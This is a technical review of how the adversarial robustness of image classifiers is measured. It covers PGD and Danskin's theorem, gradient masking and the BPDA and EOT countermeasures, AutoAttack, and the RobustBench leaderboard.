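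These results need restrictive assumptions. The network has two layers and random weights, as it would before training. The attack uses an L2 limit, and the main theorem also assumes a squared loss. For d input values, the hidden layer must have at least on the order of d^2.5 units, which is about 500 million for a CIFAR-10 image, ignoring an unknown constant factor. ε must also be small, which makes the network nearly linear inside the ball. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the trained networks that experimenters want to evaluate. Deng and colleagues found in MNIST experiments that moving away from a poor starting point became much harder after many epochs of adversarial training, and they expect the loss landscape to become very complicated as training continues.

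Methods that don't use gradients can also converge to a stationary point. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that random search with a sampling rule similar to Square Attack's can make the gradient arbitrarily small on a smooth loss with no constraints. Convergence results like this don't show which attack will find more adversarial examples.

Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient version of PGD can find an adversarial example in every case where one exists. The same limit applies to other efficient attacks, so it doesn't show that any of them is better than PGD.

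### Which version of the claim survives

Taken literally, the claim that no first-order attack does better than PGD is false for PGD with any fixed budget, loss and step size. Many gradient-based attacks in earlier sections outperform it, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, sometimes does too.

Withstanding PGD also does not imply withstanding other attacks. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 without adversarial training resisted APGD with cross-entropy, but its accuracy collapsed under APGD with the margin loss. Even a network trained against PGD can appear more robust than it is in a norm its training did not cover, as the L2 results show.

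The narrower prediction that training against PGD gives a network real resistance to other attacks under the same norm and ε has held up well. Since 2017, much stronger attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by only about two percentage points, and their MNIST network's by about one. An undiscovered attack could lower these figures further, but years of attempts have found no large weakness within the perturbation limits used to train either network.

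The reason may be that adversarial training both tests the network and changes it. PGD attacks each new version from new random starts, and training then corrects the errors PGD finds. A defence that only disrupts PGD's gradients doesn't go through this process, so a high score under PGD is much weaker evidence that it is robust.

### Danskin's theorem and adversarial training

Adversarial training also needs a way to use the perturbations that PGD finds. Ideally, each update to the parameters θ would lower the robust loss, which is the highest loss in the box:

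φ(θ) = max of L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in Δ

In practice, training treats PGD's perturbation as fixed and moves θ against the gradient of the loss at that point. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a classic result about functions defined as a maximum. For a smooth enough loss, the theorem gives the rate at which φ changes when θ moves in direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max of hᵀ∇_θL(θ, x + δ*, y) over all maximizers δ*

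If there is only one maximizer, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that maximizer, and moving against it lowers the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues claimed that when there are several maximizers, moving against the loss gradient at any one of them also lowers the robust loss.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed with a counterexample that this claim is wrong. The original proof shows that moving along the gradient raises φ, and concludes from this that moving the opposite way lowers it. That inference is valid where φ is differentiable, but it can fail where several perturbations tie for the highest loss, because φ may have a kink there.

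For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and two perturbations, A and B, tie for the highest loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is (1, 1) at A and (−2, 1) at B.

| Direction of the update | Change in loss at A | Change in loss at B | Change in robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), against the gradient at A | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| (2, −1), against the gradient at B | +1 | −5 | +1 |
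| (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The numbers are rates of change for a small step. Training on either perturbation alone raises the loss at the other, so the robust loss increases. The third direction lowers both losses, but finding it requires the gradients at both perturbations.

This objection is more relevant because the landscape experiments turned up many separate maxima with nearly equal losses, so an update that lowers one could easily leave another as the highest. Exact ties are unlikely, but a finite training step can reverse a small difference in loss. This difficulty arises even if the attack finds a perfect maximizer, so better attacks don't remove it.

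Mądry and colleagues had already acknowledged that PGD finds only local maxima. They argued that the theorem still applies if the maximization is limited to a region where PGD's perturbation has the highest loss. If that region has a unique maximizer, an update lowers the highest loss there but may raise the loss elsewhere in the box.

Latorre and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, DDi uses a finite set of adversarial examples to approximate the direction that lowers the robust loss fastest. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Latorre and colleagues, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still worked better for networks that combine batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network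 during training, with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain this.

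## Gradient masking and how to detect it

PGD can fail because the network is robust, because the attack is badly tuned, or because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but following the gradients doesn't reach them. A better step size or more iterations will fix a badly tuned attack, but overcoming masking usually requires computing a different gradient or using an attack that needs none. Bad tuning and masking can overlap, because ordinary PGD succeeds on some distorted losses after enough restarts.

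Networks can learn to mask their gradients during training, as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did in its first layer. The design of some defences also makes masking unavoidable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on such masking. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under the perturbation limits set in the original papers. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training.

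### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered if it is missing or incorrect. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel almost never changes the row, so the derivative is zero. Numerical errors can have a similar effect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that passed its outputs through log(exp(y)). Mathematically, this equals y, but computing it made the gradients unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

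Attackers can get around shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network forwards, but replaces the layer that shatters the gradients with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value x to the nearest tenth and then computes m = 5x − 2.8 from the rounded value, and the classifier errs when m is positive. At x = 0.52, the rounded value is 0.5 and m is −0.3. The true derivative is zero, but BPDA replaces rounding with the identity function and gets a derivative of 5. The attack therefore raises x. At x = 0.56, the rounded value is 0.6 and m is 0.2, so the classifier errs.

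Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 under its inventors' attack. BPDA lowered this to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for ordinary adversarial training. Adding thermometer encoding had made adversarial training less effective, because the network had learned to resist only the weaker attack.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that behave randomly, for instance by resizing the image by a random amount before classifying it. One gradient then describes only one random outcome. The attack can instead average k of them at each step:

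g = (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y; rᵢ)

Each rᵢ is an independent draw of the defence's randomness. This method, expectation over transformation (EOT), estimates the gradient of the average loss with a sampling error proportional to 1/√k. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to reduce the accuracy of a defence that randomly switches off units to 0%. When the resizing defence was proposed, an attack over many random outcomes was dismissed as "computationally impossible", but EOT reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

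Averaging wouldn't help in the rounding example because the derivative is zero at almost every point, so the average is zero too. Attacking a defence that is both random and non-differentiable needs both EOT and BPDA.

Vanishing and exploding gradients usually arise when a defence runs a long calculation to clean up the image before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies together one factor for each stage of the calculation, so a hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 2 give about 10³⁰.

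An attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating the clean-up step by searching only among images that the step leaves unchanged. If g is the clean-up and h generates such images from a variable z, then g(h(z)) = h(z), and the attack can optimize z without differentiating g. This works less well when the clean-up is imperfect. Defense-GAN replaces each MNIST image with a similar one from a generative network. Adversarial examples exist among that network's images, so a perfect version of the defence would have 0% accuracy. The real version finds similar images only approximately, so it alters the adversarial images too. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against it and succeeded on only 45% of images.

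### Logit pairing

Masking can also appear in a network with no rounding, randomness or clean-up step. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added to adversarial training a penalty on the squared difference between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version. On ImageNet, at ε = 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks, compared with 3.9% for their adversarial training without the penalty. Their attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255, so a pixel could move at most 20 brightness levels within a range 32 levels wide, and one that started near one edge could not reach the other.

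Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of images. The loss around some images was bumpier than in an undefended network, so the attack took longer to converge.

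The 27.9% and 0.6% figures may come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figure came from other, unreleased models.

Mosbach and colleagues also varied the step size and the number of restarts. They tested two other methods from the same paper, which take less computation and don't train on adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two random images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. In the table, the default and tuned attacks each use one run. The default attack takes 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 10 steps of 2/255 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The tuned attack takes 200 steps of about 0.2 on MNIST and 400 steps of 4/255 on Tiny ImageNet. The last column uses 10,000 runs on MNIST and 100 on Tiny ImageNet.

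| Network | Dataset | Default attack | Tuned attack | Tuned, many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | MNIST | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | MNIST | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, released network | Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training | Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
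| Adversarial training with logit pairing | Tiny ImageNet | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the released network appears more robust than an adversarially trained one under the default attack, but it is far less robust under the strongest attack. Poor tuning explains only part of this overestimate of robustness. On the network trained with logit squeezing, even the tuned attack needed thousands of restarts to find most of the remaining adversarial examples.

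Pairing logits with adversarial images can have some value. An MNIST network trained this way, without ordinary adversarial training, kept 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 runs of the attack. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether such networks are more robust than adversarially trained ones or only harder to attack.

### Two networks that defeat standard attacks

More steps and restarts don't always make an attack succeed. Croce and Hein tested two CIFAR-10 networks on which some well-regarded attacks fail almost completely while others succeed. One is Pang and colleagues' ResNet-110 without adversarial training, from the comparison of losses. It assigns each class a fixed point and classifies an image by the nearest one. The other, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

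| Attack | Nearest class point | Largest k activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.52% | 79.28% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 0.00% | 18.50% |

Two gradient-based attacks succeed on every image against the ResNet-110, so the gradients of its logits must be useful. The masking comes only from the cross-entropy loss. Rescaling the logits, as described earlier, addresses one common cause of this problem.

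Changing the loss is not enough on Xiao and colleagues' network. A tiny change to the image alters which activations are among the k largest, and the output jumps. The gradient is correct between jumps but doesn't predict the output after the next one. FAB, which uses the gradient to estimate where the decision boundary lies, fails on every image that the network normally classifies correctly. Square Attack compares actual outputs, so the jumps matter less. With twice the queries and ten restarts, it lowered accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

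Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image at every step. Averaging smooths out the jumps in the loss, so the attack can estimate its overall slope. The attack reduced the accuracy of two ResNet-18 versions of the defence to 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it. Xiao and colleagues had claimed 13.1% and 50.0%. The attack takes 100 steps, so it needs two million gradients per image.

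### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make an experimenter suspect gradient masking. These warning signs follow from simple facts about what an attacker can do, but each can miss a case of masking or give a false positive.

If an iterative attack keeps its best point, extra steps of the same size can't make it weaker, and it should beat FGSM. A violation can indicate gradient masking, but it can also come from a problem with the attack. PGD can lose to FGSM because its steps are too short to reach the edge of the box, and it can get worse with more steps because the code returns the last point instead of the best. This check can also miss masking, because if the gradient is zero, accuracy stays the same however many steps the attack takes.

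With no limit on ε, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the attacks in one MNIST defence's original evaluation did not reduce accuracy to 0% even at ε = 0.5. An attacker can turn every image solid grey at that ε, so the result was evidence that the attacks were too weak.

This check has also flagged networks whose measured robustness has held up. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a perturbation limit on ten images for each of six published robust models. It failed on at least two images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But one of these models, the WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra unlabelled data, keeps about 62% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy at ε = 8/255, and much stronger attacks have lowered this by only about two points.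 An attack can evidently get stuck far from the original image and still work well close to it.

A gradient-free attack shouldn't beat one that uses gradients. When it does, as on Xiao and colleagues' network, the gradient-based attack has missed adversarial examples, but the network may still be robust. For example, Square Attack beat the other three attacks in AutoAttack on eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, including one with a proven robust accuracy above 93%.

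A gradient-free attack doing worse than a gradient-based one is only weak evidence that a network isn't masking gradients. On the logit-squeezing network, the gradient-free attack SPSA left accuracy at 54.1% and one run of tuned PGD left it at 39.0%, but the true robust accuracy is at most 5.0%. Similarly, on a CIFAR-10 network trained with the bilateral method, the gradient-free Square Attack left accuracy at 64.22% and APGD with cross-entropy left it at 59.09%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 29.35%.

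Random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks fail. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence built from generative models this way, and a few thousand random perturbations reduced its MNIST accuracy to below 50%. The cause was randomness in the classifier, which also misclassified unaltered images 5–10% of the time, so submitting the same image repeatedly would also have produced errors.

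### Monitoring the attack as it runs

These checks compare the final results of different attacks. Pintor and colleagues define six indicators of problems during a single attack and suggest a fix for each.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by an average of 10% or more at random points very close to the image | Average the gradients |
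| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a harmless image | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimization | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails without a perturbation limit | Change the loss |

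The fixes were applied to published evaluations, using 100 images for each defence. An ensemble tested with only 10 steps of PGD fell from 48% accuracy to 0% with 100 steps. A defence that keeps only the largest activations fell from 67% to 9%, but two indicators were still active, so a stronger attack might lower it further. None of the indicators triggered on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one.

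The last two fixes in the table require someone to understand the defence and design a new attack. Pintor and colleagues warn that an evaluation with no active indicators may still overestimate robustness, just as software can pass all its tests and still contain bugs.

### Planting adversarial examples

Another approach is to give the attack a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds one. For each test image, they do the following:

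1. Sample random points well inside the ε-ball around the image, and others on its surface.
2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and train a new last layer to put the inner points in one class and the surface points in another.
3. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate the two sets perfectly. Otherwise, every surface point is now an adversarial example.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network.

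An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random points, using about as many queries as the attack, to make sure the test isn't too easy.

They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 defences, each broken either by a later attack or by one of their own. Eleven evaluations failed. In one, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. They discovered in the code that part of the network kept changing during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded on the test every time, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

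The test missed two flawed evaluations. One had a bug that made the attack push images away from the predicted class instead of the true class, so the attack sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The bug has no effect on the modified network, which makes no mistakes on unaltered images. The other evaluation was of the feature scattering defence, where random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal a weak attack.

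For four of the 13 defences, even the later attacks that broke them failed the test, which suggests that still stronger attacks exist. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is tailored to how a particular defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives advice on evaluating defences and a checklist of common errors. By 2020, nearly all evaluations of new defences included some kind of adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 defences they selected from three leading conferences. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

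One of the 13 tries to detect adversarial images by adding random noise and checking whether the logits change unusually. PGD's images give themselves away because the network is too confident in the wrong class. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation have the opposite problem, since their images lie so close to the decision boundary that noise often changes the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image of another class, with logits z*, and used PGD to minimize

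‖z(x + δ) − z*‖₂²

The altered image then has about the same confidence as an ordinary one. When this loss was also averaged over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the images. The detector's inventors had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no one can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. Pintor and colleagues' results support this. On another detector, APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy to 3%, while APGD with DLR left it at 68%, even though DLR was the more effective loss on Pang and colleagues' ResNet-110. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

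Some newer defences try to avoid gradient masking by design. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a module that rescales a network's activations. The module uses a smooth, learned mask instead of selecting the k largest activations, a choice the paper justifies by citing the failure of Xiao and colleagues' defence. The table compares this module with an earlier one, CAS, which suppresses some of the network's channels. All three networks are ResNet-18s adversarially trained on CIFAR-10.

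| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 85.04% | 56.96% | 49.12% | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 56.81% | 50.02% | 48.93% | 43.40% |
| Rescaling module | 84.37% | 62.43% | 58.66% | 57.01% | 47.28% |

All three networks pass the check that more steps should make the attack stronger. But CAS raises measured robustness by 1.4 points under 100-step PGD and lowers it by 0.9 under AutoAttack. The new module's gain shrinks from 9.5 points under PGD to 3.0 under AutoAttack. Its smooth mask rules out one cause of shattered gradients, but PGD still overestimates the robustness of the network with this module by at least 9.7 points, compared with at least 3.2 for the network without a module. AutoAttack wasn't designed for this mask, so an attack that targets the mask directly would be a better test of the remaining 3.0-point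 gain.

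## How much measured robustness changes with the attack

A stronger attack usually lowers the measured accuracy of an adversarially trained network by a few percentage points, but it can remove most or all of the apparent robustness of a network that masks its gradients. Measuring the effect of the attack alone requires comparing results for the same weights and the same ε.

### Two networks under stronger and stronger attacks

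Several groups have attacked the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released and the public TRADES network. In the table below, the reported figures and the results for APGD and AutoAttack come from Croce and Hein, and those for tuned PGD and MultiTargeted come from Gowal and colleagues. The last row covers two attacks that choose their starting points carefully, ODI for the first network and Adaptive Auto Attack for the second.

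| Attack | Mądry and colleagues, ε = 8/255 | TRADES, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14% | 84.92% |
| Reported figure | 47.04% | 56.43% |
| Tuned PGD, 10 runs of 20 steps | 45.18% | – |
| APGD with cross-entropy, 1 run of 100 steps | 44.75% | 55.28% |
| Tuned PGD, 180 runs of 1,000 steps | 44.51% | 53.70% |
| APGD with targeted DLR, 9 runs of 100 steps | 44.28% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 53.08% |
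| MultiTargeted | 44.03% | 53.07% |
| ODI / Adaptive Auto Attack | 44.00% | 53.01% |

The 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues reports 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. That figure isn't in the table because the paper's network probably has different weights from the released one. The paper's network classifies 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, while the released network classifies 87.14% correctly.

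AutoAttack lowers the reported robustness of the network of Mądry and colleagues by 3.0 points and that of TRADES by 3.35. A single run of APGD with cross-entropy produces most of the drop on the first network but only about a third of it on TRADES, where most of the rest comes from changing the loss. A weak attack can therefore distort a comparison even between two ordinary networks. TRADES leads by 10.5 points under APGD with cross-entropy but by 9.0 under AutoAttack.

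The last three rows differ by at most seven images in 10,000, although the attacks work quite differently.

### How AutoAttack is put together

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with targeted DLR, for 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. FAB, also for 100 steps against each of nine classes.
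4. Square Attack, for one run of up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. One of them, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and succeeds if that perturbation is no larger than ε. FAB's untargeted version needs the gradient of every class's logit at each step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses the targeted version.

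The attacks run in sequence, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a network classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of them. APGD with DLR then broke one of the remaining 27, which left accuracy at 52%. An ordinary PGD attack from the Foolbox library had left it at 58%.

Croce and Hein wanted the attacks to differ because each one fails badly on some network. They compared each attack with the best of the four on the 49 networks in their main study. APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse than the best, Square Attack up to 70, FAB up to 59 and targeted DLR up to 12.

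On ordinary adversarially trained networks, adding the other attacks barely lowers accuracy. The WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra unlabelled data has 59.54% accuracy under targeted DLR alone and 59.53% under all four attacks together. The combination helps more on unusual defences, where different attacks succeed on different images. One network trained with the bilateral method has 31.19% accuracy under the best single attack and 29.35% under all four.

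### Re-testing 49 published networks

The 49 networks are all deterministic and came from papers on robust training, most of them published at leading conferences. For 48 of the networks, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The median reduction was 3.9 points, but it was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

The one exception was a network trained with local linearization. Its developers had already attacked it with 180 runs of 200 steps and reported 52.81% robust accuracy, which differs from AutoAttack's 52.84% by three images.

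Networks trained with methods close to the original adversarial training typically lost two to five points. The large reductions were mostly among less conventional defences, and they changed the ranking. The table below covers seven of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, with their ranks among all 25.

| Network | Reported | AutoAttack | Rank by reported figure | Rank under AutoAttack |
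|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | 1 | 17 |
| Bilateral training, second network | 66.9% | 26.93% | 2 | 22 |
| Extra unlabelled data | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3 | 1 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 4 | 16 |
| Bilateral training, first network | 58.6% | 29.35% | 5 | 21 |
| Local linearization | 52.81% | 52.84% | 13 | 5 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% | 17 | 10 |

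Four of the five networks with the highest reported figures turned out to be less robust than the 2017 network, although their reported figures were at least 11 points higher. Zhang and Xu's 2020 adversarial-interpolation network kept 71.40% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, which was higher than they had reported.

These 49 networks are not a random sample of published defences, since some developers didn't reply to requests for their models. Croce and Hein also had to retrain a few networks from released code. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, so small differences may be due to the choice of images.

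### Is AutoAttack too expensive or too strong?

AutoAttack can run almost 10,000 forward and backward passes on an image without finding an adversarial example, so it is slowest on the most robust networks. Croce and Hein say, however, that its computational budget is similar to the average for the evaluations they re-tested.

Another criticism of AutoAttack is that it succeeds too often to be informative. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack alters images so heavily at ε = 8/255 that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, so few attacks would succeed in practice.

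This is an objection to the threat model more than to the attack. The ε-box contains every perturbation up to a given size, whether or not a detector would flag it, and AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector could include it in the loss, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they defeated a detector based on random noise. The detection results show that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect, but not that every adversarial image in the box is.

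In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) cited this criticism when they chose FGSM and PGD over AutoAttack to compare 326 ImageNet models. Their robustness score is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on unaltered images. The average score was 0.20 with FGSM and PGD but 0.04 with AutoAttack, because AutoAttack made accuracy collapse in nearly every model without adversarial training. The two versions of the score had a rank correlation of 0.64.

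Hesse and colleagues report that almost none of their other conclusions depended on this choice. But the choice matters a great deal for robustness itself, as their averages for two groups of models show:

| Group | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 11 adversarially trained models | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 19 ordinary models trained for 600 epochs | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The adversarially trained models score higher under AutoAttack than under FGSM and PGD, so the two tests probably used different perturbation limits, and only scores in the same column can be safely compared. The ordinary models look almost as robust as the adversarially trained ones under FGSM and PGD, but have almost no robustness under AutoAttack. These low scores are correct at that ε, because every successful attack produces an image that the model misclassifies. A benchmark meant to tell undefended models apart could keep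 the strong attack and use a smaller ε.

### Randomized defences

The standard version of AutoAttack is poorly suited to randomized classifiers, so Croce and Hein use a modified version for them. In this version, APGD averages 20 gradients at every step, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes. FAB is omitted because its images barely cross the decision boundary.

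In nine evaluations of six randomized networks, they measured a lower accuracy than reported every time, by more than 10 points in seven cases. The accuracy of one network, JEM-10, fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.92% at ε = 8/255. Experimenters can therefore still use AutoAttack on a classifier they know is randomized, but they have to choose the right version.

### RobustBench and defences that fit the test

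The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and excludes the defences that are hardest to evaluate. Croce and colleagues accept only networks that generally have nonzero input gradients, make deterministic predictions and don't run an optimization loop when they classify an image. They argue that defences without these properties often obstruct gradient-based attacks without adding much robustness, although they make an exception for methods with provable guarantees. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show whether a particular randomized or test-time defence works.

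As of April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million extra synthetic images ranked first of 99 entries for CIFAR-10, correctly classifying 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with accuracy under AutoAttack about 30 points lower. That gap is about ten times the amount by which AutoAttack lowered the older network's reported accuracy, so better attacks have not cancelled out the progress in training.

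*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a Swin-L by Xu and colleagues in first place for ImageNet in mid-2026. In the paper's own test, which takes less compute, that network had 58.3% accuracy at ε = 4/255. The sixth-ranked network had 58.5%, which is ten more correct images out of 5,000.

Small differences on the leaderboard can also come from the threat model. RobustBench tested TRADES and several other networks at ε = 0.031, which is 7.9 brightness levels instead of 8. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of TRADES by about 4 points per level on average, so testing it at the full 8 levels may lower its accuracy by about another 0.4 points. That would move TRADES from 53.08% to below the 52.84% that the local-linearization network has at the full 8/255.

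A defence can also do well on a fixed test by being hard for that particular test to attack. Croce and colleagues therefore welcome attacks designed for individual defences, and the leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Four entries add a component to a network that is also on the leaderboard, so readers can check whether the component helps. One component, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in a network's internal features around their average values. Another, a neural ODE block, processes the features by solving a differential equation.

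| Component and original network | Original, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

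The CIFAR-100 figures come from a separate RobustBench table. In all four cases, the component seems to add 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but under the strongest attack the network is less robust with it than without it. By contrast, the original networks' lowest known accuracies are at most 0.02 points below their AutoAttack results.

The stronger attacks were simple. For MeanSparse, running APGD with BPDA was enough. For the neural ODE, attackers added images made by running APGD on the original network. AutoAttack can warn that its result may be unreliable, and the leaderboard marks the neural ODE entry as potentially unreliable. It doesn't mark the MeanSparse entries for CIFAR-10, so a missing warning is not good evidence that a result is accurate.

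### The same attack in different libraries

An attack's name doesn't guarantee its strength either. *AttackBench* (2024) compares gradient-based attacks by a measure called optimality. The benchmark plots a network's accuracy under an attack against perturbation size, and optimality measures how closely this curve follows the best results from all the attacks tested. The measure covers many values of ε, while most evaluations use one.

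*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports results for 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib library but 26% in ART. APGD's original code also did well, so the problem is ART's implementation, not the algorithm. This gap is much larger than the gaps between most of the losses and step-size rules that researchers compare.

The summary also warns against judging attacks by speed. The VFGA attack is very fast because it stops early, but its success rate and optimality drop on more complex networks. Some other attacks have high optimality but need a lot of computation.

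Optimality measures attacks relative to each other, so the best can score close to 100% even if all 102 miss the same adversarial examples. *AttackBench* also leaves out gradient-free attacks, so it would miss cases like the MNIST networks on which Square Attack is the strongest attack in AutoAttack.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still test robustness with attacks of very different strength. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* uses untargeted PGD on the image to compare two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama started with lower accuracy and lost less of it under attack. Because the paper uses only one kind of attack, the smaller loss could mean that Llama is more robust or that PGD works less well on it. AutoAttack can't easily show which is true, because its margin losses assume a fixed list of classes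 and these models answer in free text.

To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* runs AutoAttack without FAB, with 40 steps instead of 100, and on only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The paper estimates that these changes make its accuracies about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. For the four CIFAR-10 networks it re-tests, the differences range from zero to 0.6 points. With 2,500 images, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so the choice of images could account for much of these differences.

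Leaving out FAB to save computation is reasonable when testing ordinary adversarially trained networks, but less so for new defences. In Croce and Hein's main results, FAB was the strongest single attack on five of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks, and all five were trained with unusual methods.

The defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* replaces a network's last layer with a rule that assigns each image to the nearest of several reference points, which are calculated partly from the predictions for the other images in the same batch. The predictions can jump when an image changes slightly, so the paper also runs APGD on two smoother stand-ins for the network and tests the resulting images on the real one. Under this evaluation, accuracy on the leading CIFAR-10 network rises from 74.1% to 76.4%.

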